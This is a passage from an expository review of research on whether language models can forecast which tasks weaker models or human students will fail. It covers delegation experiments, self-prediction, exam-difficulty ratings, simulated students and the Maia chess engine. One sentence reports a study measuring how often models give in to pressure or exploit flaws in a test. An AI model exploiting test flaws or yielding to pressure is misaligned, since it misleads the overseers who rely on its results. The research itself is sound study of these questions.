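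The models' own predictions were much worse. The correlation was 0.43 when they saw the exact questions and predicted their own results, and 0.40 when they predicted the results of "capable AI agents in general". In this case, the models' main weakness was an inaccurate idea of what language models find hard, rather than a lack of knowledge about the particular model. The measurements are for whole subjects, though, and models may differ more on individual questions.

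A general sense of difficulty is also much less accurate on questions that only some models can answer, where it would be most useful for a strong model's predictions. Moran and Whiting used the models' yes-or-no replies to build a single scale of expected difficulty, and their results to build one of actual difficulty. On SQuAD, the two scales had a correlation of 0.59. This fell to 0.23 when they kept only questions that between 10% and 90% of models answered correctly and between 10% and 90% had expected to answer correctly. On Omni-MATH the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.08, and on MATH from 0.21 to zero.

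Some of this drop is a statistical effect, because leaving out the easiest and hardest questions lowers almost any correlation with difficulty. But the drop still matters for deciding what to delegate. Models disagree on any task that a strong model can do and a weak one can't, so a forecast that is accurate mainly for tasks that every model can do or that none can gives little help with that decision.

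Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they reply, can also answer whether they could solve a problem by solving it. Moran and Whiting found that they often did this on MATH. Solving the problem gives a model good information about its own ability, but it is a poor way to predict whether a weaker model will succeed, as the Rasch example showed.

### Strong models forecasting much weaker ones

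In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to forecast the benchmark scores of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They collected 2,290 published results and wrote a description of each test. The descriptions covered the task, data and scoring but left out the benchmark's name and any results. GPT-5 used the description to predict a score from 0 to 100.

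Its forecasts were off by 14.7 points on average for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 for results from 2025. Guessing the overall average every time would have been off by 21.4 and 23.0 points. In a small comparison, seven PhD students in the field made 20 forecasts each and were off by 19.6 points on average, a little better than guessing the average for those tests (21.7). GPT-5 did better than the students on the same tests.

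Some of the published scores may have been in GPT-5's training data, so Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 results from newly published papers. With access to web search, GPT-5 had an average error of 14.1 points. The average error was 9.3 points for the 23 forecasts in which it reported more than 50% confidence. Its reported confidence is therefore somewhat useful for identifying reliable forecasts, although 23 is a small sample.

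It was also better than chance at ranking parts of the same benchmark by difficulty, and it was right more often when the true scores were further apart. As with teachers, predicting the order seems to be easier than predicting the exact scores.

Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts of accuracy. In 34% of these, GPT-5 forecast a score too close to what random guessing would give. In 32% it underestimated how errors build up over several steps, and in 22% it assumed that the tested model's general ability would carry over to the task. A strong model could easily underestimate how a weaker model's errors build up. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete ten steps without an error 82% of the time, but one that gets each step right 90% of the time will do so only 35% of the time.

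These experiments don't show that GPT-5 could adjust its forecasts to a particular weak model. Both targets were large general-purpose models, and Park and colleagues did not test forecasts for small ones. A score for a whole benchmark also doesn't show which questions a model gets wrong.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, predict how two much weaker models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, would behave in single cases. In one case, a user had asked Gemma to explain code containing a function whose inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

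The forecaster saw the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the chance that the change would alter Gemma's behaviour. To do this, the forecaster had to know how the code works and also realise that the names mislead Gemma. The best physics teachers did something similar when they predicted which wrong answer their students would choose.

Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro three tools for reading the weaker model's internal activity, but the tools didn't improve any of their forecasts. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the results of thousands of such experiments on itself, its AUROC on new cases came within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8, which had no such training. However, the test cases all had a clear cause that one change to the prompt could reveal, and many ordinary mistakes may not have one.

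### Do models have special access to themselves?

Researchers say a model has privileged access when it has information about its own ability that no outsider could find out. If a weak model had it, a strong model would do better to use the weak model's self-reports than to make its own forecast. The usual test trains two models on identical data about one of them, then checks whether that model predicts its own behavior more accurately than the other model does.

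The evidence is mixed on whether models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. According to Moran and Whiting, Felix Binder and colleagues had earlier shown that fine-tuned models could predict their own behaviour better than outside observers. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

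In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to estimate how likely a change to a prompt is to alter a model's answer. Models did not consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models could, and a stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. However, one pair of models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage for self-prediction on this task.

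Blandfort and Pawar reached a similar conclusion about behaviour in general, including how often models give in to pressure or exploit flaws in a test. Models' predictions about their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.27 with that behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The newest models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, also made self-predictions that matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

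By contrast, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a model's explanations of its answers help another model predict how it will answer similar questions. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. A second model saw the answer and predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, once with the first model's explanation and once without. The explanations reduced the number of errors the second model made by between 11% and 36.5%.

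Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For all five families of models, the replacements removed a smaller share of the second model's errors, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when they came from a stronger model. If the second model is wrong 30% of the time without an explanation, even the largest of these differences changes its accuracy by only 1.3 points.

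In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added patterns associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. They noticed it before writing anything that could have revealed it, so they must have had some access to their internal state.

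Both sets of results could be right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A model might be able to identify that a patient's age influenced its answer without being able to tell whether the answer is correct. Correctness also depends on the facts, and a model that has learned something false may have no internal sign of the error. Privileged access to its reasoning would then do little to help it predict its own score.

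Similarity between models could also explain the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. Two models with similar training may use similar criteria, so each could explain the other's answers well without any introspection. The experiment can't rule this out because the replacement explanations always came from a different model family. A fairer comparison would use explanations from a closely related model, such as a slightly larger version from the same company.

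Being a different model doesn't seem to put a strong model at much of a disadvantage in predicting which questions a weaker model will answer correctly. The weaker model's estimates of its own chances are not much more accurate than other models' estimates, and are often too high.

### What improves the forecasts

The most reliable way to improve a forecast is to give the predictor the weaker model's past results. Xiao and colleagues tried this without training. They had Qwen3-32B judge the answers of the smaller Llama3.1-8B and gave it five similar past questions, with Llama's responses and whether each was right. The examples raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC from 0.833 to 0.862 and lowered its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, from 0.161 to 0.103. Qwen3-8B gained nothing from the same kind of examples, so a predictor may need a certain level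 of ability to use them.

Training on results from other models also improves predictions. Xiao and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B predictor, which they call a generalized correctness model, on results from eight models at once. For all eight, it had a higher AUROC than a predictor trained on that model alone, by 0.041 on average. Much of what it learned about one model evidently applied to the others.

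The ranking also carried over to a new type of question better than the probabilities did. On TriviaQA, the predictor trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896, against 0.895 for one trained on TriviaQA itself, but its calibration error was 0.105, against 0.023. Correcting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. A strong model that already ranks tasks well may therefore need only a small sample of the weak model's results to turn the ranking into usable probabilities.

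A model has no special advantage in interpreting its own record. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their past behaviour, the models' predictions of what they would do in new situations correlated at 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28.

Averaging the measured behaviour of the other models did even better, at 0.53. The results of similar models are therefore a good substitute when the weak model has no record of its own, but only where models behave alike. On one test of whether agents follow company policies, where nearly all of the variation was specific to each model, the average of the other models was useless (-0.09).

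In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict, before answering a question, what grade their answer would get. Llama 3.3 70B graded the answers as "great", "ok" or "bad" on five datasets. The smaller models' predictions were typically no better than random guessing. The researchers then gave each model a report card showing the grade it had received most often on each dataset, and the accuracy of small models' predictions rose by as much as 55% on average. Fine-tuning small models on past grades improved their accuracy by up to 52%.

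These gains may be less impressive than they look, because small models fail almost every problem on a competition mathematics dataset. A model that recognises the type of problem and copies "bad" from its card will usually be right without knowing anything about the particular question. The card still corrects a large error in the level of the forecasts. A strong model could presumably read a weak model's card just as easily, but Ashley and colleagues tested only models' predictions about themselves.

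What a model is asked to rate also matters. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete tasks and then rate their confidence, the effort the task took, their ability and four other qualities. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On ordinary tasks, the best rating had an AUROC 8 to 10 points higher than confidence. This gain is exaggerated because the best rating was picked after seeing the results, but effort did better often enough that the difference is unlikely to be luck. Effort was most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked better for recalling facts. A strong model might give better forecasts if asked how much work a task would be for the weaker model, but the models in this study rated only their own work.

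A weaker model's reasoning about whether it can answer a question can predict its success better than its final judgement does. Moran and Whiting trained a very simple classifier on features of the question and of what models wrote while deciding whether they could answer it, such as length and the number of words like "maybe" and "wait". For Gemini Flash on legal questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.788, while the model's own confidence was no better than guessing. The classifier also beat the model's confidence on MATH and MMLU-Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. If such a simple classifier can extract this information, a strong model reading the same text should be able to extract at least as much.

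### Choosing a helper

A lead model has to decide which tasks to delegate and, if it has several helpers, which helper gets each one. A general sense of how hard each task is can be enough to decide what to delegate, provided the helper struggles with the same tasks as other models. It can't help the lead model choose between helpers, because it ranks the tasks in the same order for all of them.

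In the two delegation experiments described earlier, the lead models' choices did not match their helpers' strengths well. Gu and Lin's lead model seems to have delegated too much, and Arya and Jain's too little. A general instruction to trust helpers less would therefore have made Arya and Jain's system worse.

Another way to choose between helpers is to ask each one whether it can do the task. Moran and Whiting tested whether the more confident model does better, using questions where one model expected to succeed and another did not. The relationship between confidence and success was very weak, with Kendall's tau averaging 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. For pairs of models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship practically disappeared.

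The main exception was MATH, where it averaged 0.072, almost entirely because of pairs in which one model was a reasoning model and could solve the problem before replying. Models also differ in how readily they answer "yes", and these tendencies persist across benchmarks. The Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. A lead that always picked the most confident helper would often pick the one with the lowest threshold for answering "yes".

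How accurately a lead model must forecast a helper's success depends on whether it can check the helper's work. Suppose the lead would spend $10 doing a task itself, a helper's attempt costs $1 and a reliable check costs $3. If the check finds a failure, the lead does the task itself. Delegating then costs $4 plus $10 times the chance of failure, which is less than $10 whenever the helper's chance of success is above 40%. The forecast only has to establish whether that chance is above 40%. If the lead can't check the work, a failure may go unnoticed and cost far more than $10, so the forecast has to be much more accurate. Strong models are much better at marking answers than at forecasting which will be right, so the best tasks for them to delegate are those that are cheap to check.

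### When the weaker model does the predicting

Small models can also predict which questions large models will answer correctly. This is useful when a cheap model is used to judge whether an expensive model's answer is trustworthy. Predicting a stronger model's success is a different problem from predicting a weaker one's, because the model making the prediction often can't verify the answer.

Training on enough past results can make up for much of what a small predictor doesn't know, but a predictor that knows the subject still has an advantage. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter predictor on results from eight models, and it had an AUROC of 0.849 when judging Llama3-70B's answers. Llama's confidence in its own answers reached only 0.584 without training and 0.788 after training on its own results. The comparison with the trained Llama is fairer, although the small predictor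 had learned from eight times as much data. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on Llama's results alone, scored highest, at 0.875.

Xiao and colleagues used the small predictor's forecasts to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to accept. With the error rate among accepted answers held at 5%, the system could answer 30% more questions than it could using Llama's own confidence. The predictor also worked on Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was not in its training data. Its AUROC there was 0.877, practically the same as that of a predictor trained specifically on Qwen3-32B.

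Without such a broad record, a weaker model predicts poorly which questions a stronger one will answer correctly. Gemma's 4-billion-parameter version, trained to judge the 27-billion version's answers, was correct 79.4% of the time. Accepting every answer would have been correct 78.8% of the time. When the larger version judged the smaller one's answers, it improved far more on the smaller one's self-assessment.

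Explanations can partly compensate for a predictor being weaker than the model it predicts. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 mini were among the predictors in experiments by Mayne and colleagues. Both are weaker than many of the models whose answers they predicted, but their predictions improved after they read those models' explanations. However, between 6% and 9% of the leading models' explanations led every predictor to predict the wrong answer.

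The Rasch model helps explain why predicting a stronger model is hard in a different way. In the earlier example, the weak model has a 12% chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 correctly, and the strong model has an 88% chance. If we add a question of difficulty 3, their chances on it are 2% and 50%. The weak model fails both questions nearly every time, so its own attempts barely distinguish the one that is easy for the strong model from the one that the strong model fails half the time. The weak model's successes are more informative, because a question it can answer is almost certainly easy for the strong model. When a strong model predicts a weak one, its failures are the informative results, because a question it fails is almost certainly too hard for the weak model.

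## Predicting human learners by rating questions and by playing the student

Human students are a good test of whether a model can judge what a weaker mind finds hard, because examination boards have already measured how difficult thousands of questions are for students. To predict how students will do, researchers either ask a language model to rate the difficulty of each question or have it answer as a student and look at what it gets wrong.

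### Rating exam questions

Li and colleagues distinguish models as actors from models as observers. They asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from four exams. The models saw the correct answer along with each question, so they could judge its difficulty without solving it. Each question's actual difficulty came from students' results. On the USMLE, the licensing exam for doctors in the United States, more than 300 medical students had tried each question.

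The table gives rank correlations with the questions' difficulty for students. For the last column, Li and colleagues had the models take the exams and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models.

| Exam | Questions | Ratings, average of 21 models | Ratings, GPT-4.1 | Ratings, GPT-5 | Difficulty for the models themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USMLE (medicine) | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
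| Cambridge (English reading) | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| SAT Math | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Average | | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

GPT-4.1 had the best average. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on all four exams but was worse at ranking the questions by difficulty on three of them. Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger and more capable does not reliably improve their judgement of difficulty. This holds among the strongest models, but the weakest models were also the worst judges. Llama 2 7B averaged 0.04, and Qwen2.5 improved from 0.24 with 7 billion parameters to 0.35 with 32 billion. A model seems to need some ability to judge difficulty, but at some point further ability stops helping.

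The models' ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale, so they underestimated how hard the questions were for students. The ratings also agreed more with one another than with the students' results, and averaging over models can't remove an error that they all share. Combining the best models' ratings raised the correlation on SAT Math from 0.56 to 0.66, but on the USMLE each additional model made the combined rating worse.

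Li and colleagues attribute the errors to the curse of knowledge. The exams were certainly too easy for the models to learn much from their own failures. At least 90% of the models could answer 76% of the USMLE questions, and 70% of the third that students found hardest. But a model that judged students by its own experience would at least give its highest difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong, and these models barely did so. Their ratings predicted their own errors with an average AUROC of 0.56, and GPT-5's reached 0.67. Teachers' estimates, by contrast, followed their own sense of difficulty too closely.

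The last column of the table shows that question difficulty for the 21 models was only weakly correlated with difficulty for students, although the correlation would probably be higher if the models had answered more questions wrong. A model that learned to rate difficulty perfectly for students could therefore still be poor at predicting which questions are hard for a small language model.

### Newer models on medical exams

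The newest model in that study was GPT-5, from 2025. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested later models on 201 of the same 667 USMLE questions and on 158 questions from the PANCE, the equivalent exam for physician assistants. Each model rated each question's difficulty as a percentile from 0 to 100.

| Model | Rank correlation, USMLE | Rank correlation, PANCE | Average rating, USMLE | Average rating, PANCE |
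| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 25 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.42 | 19 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 39 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.32 | 55 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.16 | 0.19 | 53 | 47 |

Claude Opus 5's correlation of 0.44 on the USMLE is higher than GPT-5's 0.36, but with 201 questions, a correlation of this size is uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction. The improvement since 2024 is clearer, and Opus 5 achieved it without training on USMLE questions whose difficulty was known. In a public contest that year to predict USMLE difficulty, 17 teams trained systems on the other 466 questions, and the winner reached 0.25.

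Percentile ratings should average about 50. On the USMLE, the two weakest models in the table averaged close to that, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19 and never rated a question above 68. So the models that ranked the questions best also misjudged the exam's overall difficulty the most. As with forecasts about other models, a small sample of real results would be enough to correct this error.

Xiong and colleagues also tried to teach the models what makes a question hard. Claude Opus 5 read several hundred questions from each exam with their real difficulties and wrote a guide to the patterns it found. Questions were easy when every clue pointed to the same answer, and hard when the most striking clue was misleading, several answers were defensible, or the answer depended on a rarely taught fact. One PANCE question asks which condition in a patient's history rules out a copper contraceptive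 coil. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body, but the history also contains blood clots and an ectopic pregnancy, which sound more alarming. In one version of the guide, Opus 5 warned against rating a question as easy just because the fact it tests seems elementary to a language model.

With the guide, models spread their ratings more widely, and most of the commercial ones became better at placing questions in five broad bands of difficulty. But the rank correlations of all five commercial models fell on both exams, by only 0.01 for Opus 5 and by 0.03 to 0.10 for the others. The guide describes plausible causes of difficulty but not how much each one matters in a particular question. Teachers who can list the causes still misjudge this.

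Asking models to compare questions worked better than asking them to rate each one. In a companion study, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) decide which of two questions was harder. Each question was compared with at least 40 others, and the models judged every pair twice, with the order reversed. The researchers converted the wins and losses into a single scale, much like chess ratings. For the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, this raised the rank correlation from 0.35 to 0.42 on the USMLE training questions and from 0.41 to 0.44 on the PANCE ones. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave most of the benefit. Comparing two questions doesn't require information about the students' ability, which the models mostly lacked.

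Xiong and colleagues then had 13 open-weight models answer the questions. The probability a model put on the correct answer was a better guide to a question's difficulty for people than whether the model got it right. On the USMLE, the most informative probabilities came from a mid-sized model, Mistral Small 3.1. Both results fit the earlier Rasch example, where the strong model's right answers were little help in estimating difficulty. However, adding these signals to the comparisons raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03, which could be chance. The best combinations of signals from open-weight models reached correlations of 0.45 and 0.49, level with Opus 5's direct ratings.

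### Do models know more than they report?

Gemma 4 ranked the questions better when it compared pairs, even though the comparisons gave it no new information about students. Some of a model's information about difficulty must therefore get lost when it has to produce a single number. Researchers can look for this information in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a question. They can do this with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers. They fit the weights on questions of known difficulty, then check whether the sum predicts the difficulty of other questions.

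Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students. The probes used the model's activations after it had read the problem but before it began to answer. One predicted how hard the problem was for students, and another predicted the model's own pass rate. For comparison, the researchers made both predictions from weighted word counts alone. The figures are rank correlations.

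| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty for students, probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for students, word counts | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own pass rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Model's own pass rate, word counts | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The probes predicted difficulty for students from a model's activations much more accurately than they predicted the model's own chance of success. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), an earlier study of 60 models, found a similar gap. Its best probe reached 0.88 for students' difficulty on AMC problems and 0.58 for difficulty based on language models' results. The two figures came from different sets of questions, so the 2026 study, which used the same problems for both, is better evidence.

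The gap doesn't prove that models contain more information about students' difficulties than about their own. The pass rates for GPT-OSS-20B were rough because they came from five attempts per problem. Pass rates also hardly vary when a model solves most problems, so a probe has little variation to predict. Overall, the probes for a model's own success still predicted its failures better than students' difficulties did.

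The gap between the probe's 0.87 and the average of 0.28 for the models' ratings doesn't show that models hold information about difficulty that they can't express in ratings. The questions were different, and the probe was trained on thousands of student results, while the models that gave ratings were given none. A predictor trained the same way on word counts reaches 0.72 without any understanding of students. A fairer test would train the model on the same student results and then have it rate the AMC problems.

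GPT-OSS-20B does show some of this knowledge in its behaviour. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that it wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found harder, even when it solved them reliably. The length of a model's reasoning might therefore predict what students find hard better than the model's own judgment of difficulty, just as ratings of effort predicted models' own failures better than ratings of confidence.

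Poor reporting probably explains part of the failure, since comparisons and averages recover some accuracy. On the medical exams it can't explain all of it, because ratings, comparisons and combinations of the two all peaked just below 0.5. The difficulty of these questions may also be hard to predict because their writers follow rules against long-winded wording and accidental hints, which removes many features that could reveal it. An earlier system trained on 12,038 USMLE questions reached only 0.32.

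### Playing a weak student

Li and colleagues also tested whether the same 21 models could imitate students, telling them to take the exams as a weak, an average or a strong student. The researchers gave little detail about what such students know, because they wanted to see the models' own assumptions. The role usually changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1 did slightly better as a weak student on all four exams, rising from 88.8% to 91.5% on SAT Reading and Writing.

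Averaging a model's difficulty ratings over the roles improved them, raising GPT-5's rank correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51, and the average for all models from 0.28 to 0.35. Adopting a single role could make a model's ratings better or worse. Li and colleagues think averaging cancelled out random variation and that the models were not really imagining different students. Averaging the same number of ratings without any roles would test this.

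Telling a model to play a "weak student" is a vague instruction. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that a simulation needs an explicit account of what the student knows, which misconceptions the student has, and whether either can change. The model should then make the same mistake wherever the misconception applies and do everything else at the student's normal level. The central difficulty, which they call the competence paradox, is that developers train models to be as capable as possible, but the simulation requires partial knowledge.

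Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated children who had this kind of detailed profile. Teachers use the simulations to practise drawing out a child's thinking. One of the children is Raphael, a third-grader who has just worked out that 325 - 74 = 351. In each column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger:

- ones: 5 - 4 = 1
- tens: 7 - 2 = 5, although the 7 is in the number he is taking away
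- hundreds: 3, with nothing to subtract

According to the model's instructions, Raphael knows subtraction facts up to 20 by heart, can name the columns and understands carrying in addition. The instructions also list what he can't do, such as borrow from the next column or check a subtraction by adding. If the teacher explains borrowing, he may follow her directions for a moment, but he goes back to his own method on the next problem.

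To stay in role, the model has to recognise each new subtraction, even inside a story, and apply Raphael's method to it without revealing the right answer or hinting that anything is wrong. One teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. The model gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 that Raphael's method produces.

Knowledge can also leak through what the simulated child says about himself. In one conversation, the simulated Raphael explained that he had probably gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time. Raphael could not have made this accurate diagnosis, but the model's instructions describe the misconception. Models also erred by making Raphael too unsure of himself. Asked to take 70 from 120, one answered "I don't know" when Raphael would have confidently answered 150.

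Xu and colleagues analysed 130 conversations between teachers and three simulated children. Knowing too much about the subject accounted for 67% of the departures from Raphael's profile, 55% in a fifth-grade science task and 37% in a first-grade addition task. Understanding their own errors too well accounted for another 8% to 12%. About one reply in seven broke the profile in Raphael's conversations, but this overstates the usual rate because the researchers chose only conversations with at least one violation.

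They then put several models back into situations where GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much knowledge. When GPT-5.3-chat saw only the teacher's question about subtraction, it broke Raphael's profile again 62% of the time. When it also saw the earlier conversation, it did so 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how the conversation was presented. Single-question tests would therefore make a simulated student look more faithful than it is. More capable models generally broke the profile less often, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in conversation with high reasoning effort than with none.

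### Knowing the limit and keeping to it

Raphael's profile is hard for a model to play because the model has to follow a faulty procedure as well as withhold the correct one. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested withholding alone. In one scene, a game character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character what they said. The model playing the character can read Spanish, but its input includes a list of the languages the character knows, which doesn't include Spanish.

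A reply that mentions a warehouse could be a lucky guess, so each of the 480 scenes has a twin that hides a different object in a different place. Zhang counted how often replies named a hidden fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they named one from the twin, so that lucky guesses cancel out. A score of 100 points means that every reply named a hidden fact from its own scene.

Eleven open-weight models averaged 67 points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech the character could not hear. When asked separately, ten of the eleven correctly answered, in at least 87% of scenes, that the character did not understand the speech. In the scenes where the models answered correctly, the score was still 68. One character claimed not to understand a word and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though." These models clearly fail to use information about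 the character that they can report correctly.

The best proprietary models avoid it, so models can evidently learn to keep a secret on a character's behalf. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored no more than 1 point in any of the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 no more than 5.4. They still shared what the character was allowed to know in about 99% of replies, so they were not just refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 with the list of languages, but only 3 when it reasoned for longer.

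This skill is fragile in some models. Gemma 4 31B's score on unheard speech rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the data describing the scene. A combination of such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

The reliable remedy is to give the model only what the character can observe. This works because the secret is a single sentence in the input, which can be left out. A developer can't remove a model's ability to subtract in the same way, so success at keeping secrets is weak evidence that a model can play Raphael, and even weaker evidence that it could act out a small language model, whose gaps nobody has written down.

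### Mistakes that look like a student's

A simulated student can also reason differently from a real student even when it stays within its supposed knowledge. Borchers and colleagues had GPT-4.1 continue the spoken thoughts of ten chemistry students, using the same recordings in which it had overestimated their success. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model gave a full solution that connected the amount of glucose to the amount of hydrogen. When a student decided to ask for a second hint, the model explained the whole problem.

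GPT-4.1's continuations followed much more closely from the student's previous words than the student's real next thought did. The difference grew when the model also saw the chemistry problem, the student's entries and the tutor's feedback, so more context made its imitation of a novice less convincing. However, the instructions only asked the model to play a novice, so these results don't show how well it could do with a detailed profile.

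Models have done better when asked to make a mistake on purpose. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, gave five models 37 exercises from an introductory Java course. Each model had to write programs that ran but contained exactly one logical error of the kind a student might make. The researchers found a close match for each program among 74,080 different wrong answers from real students, then counted the edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's.

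| Model | Average edits to the closest student program, best prompt | Worst prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 16 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 81 | 101 |

Claude Sonnet 4's programs were consistently close to those of real students, while programs from GPT-5, which is very capable at programming, were far from them with every prompt. The measure doesn't adjust for length, so a model that writes long programs will look less like a student even if its mistakes are realistic. But the test was easy for all five models in another way, because a generated program scores well if it resembles any one of roughly 2,000 student programs for that exercise, however unusual that student's mistake was.

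Two annotators then judged 401 programs without knowing who had written them, and took 84% of Claude's for human work. Keramati and colleagues conclude that experts can't tell Claude's programs from students'. The 84% doesn't establish this, because the study doesn't report how often the annotators also took real students' programs for human, and they may have answered "human" most of the time regardless of who wrote the program.

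The annotators also rated Claude's errors as more plausible than the students' real ones, 4.3 against 3.8 out of 5. Claude mostly made textbook mistakes. Faulty conditions made up 46% of its errors and 25% of the students'. 7% of Claude's errors fitted no single category, compared with 28% of the students', which often had several things wrong at once. This is partly because Claude was told to include exactly one error. Still, a teacher who prepared for a class with Claude's examples would see neater misunderstandings than the students really have.

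Writing a believable wrong program is also easier than forecasting students' mistakes. A model can start from the correct program and introduce a familiar mistake without predicting which students would make it or how many.

### Chess engines and weak players

Chess shows most clearly what it takes to imitate a weaker player well. Computers have played better than any human for about two decades, every player has a rating, and websites keep records of hundreds of millions of games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested how often a program could predict the exact move made by players rated from 1100 to 1900. They used games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was 1525.

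The usual way to weaken a chess engine is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Stockfish, then the computer world champion, with 15 different limits. They also tested Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, using versions saved during its training, from early ones that play badly to late ones that are stronger than any human.

Then they built Maia, which has a similar design to Leela but learns from people's games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one narrow range of ratings. Maia picks the move a person is most likely to make, without looking ahead.

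| Program | Players it predicted best | Share of their moves predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish, 1 move deep | rated 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 5 moves deep | rated 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, 15 moves deep | rated 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, very early in training | rated 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, late in training | rated 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | rated 1200 | 50.8% |
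| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | rated 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | rated 1900 | 52.9% |

Every version of Stockfish, however weak, predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The strongest version was the best predictor even for fairly weak players. Limiting the engine made it lose more games, but not in the way a beginner does. A shallow search still examines every possible reply within its limit, while a beginner may overlook an obvious capture. Very early versions of Leela also played poorly, and predicted only about a quarter of weak players' moves.

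A strong model can lower its score to match a weaker model's without predicting which questions the weaker model will get wrong. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model imitates it by deliberately failing a random 40%. Their scores will match, but on any one question they will have the same result only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This is worse than always predicting that the weak model will succeed, which would be right 60% of the time.

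Maia was much better than Leela at predicting which mistakes people make, and it was still better on serious blunders. Each version of Maia did best on players near the level it was trained on. Letting Maia look ahead made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points, because the extra calculation steered it towards good moves.

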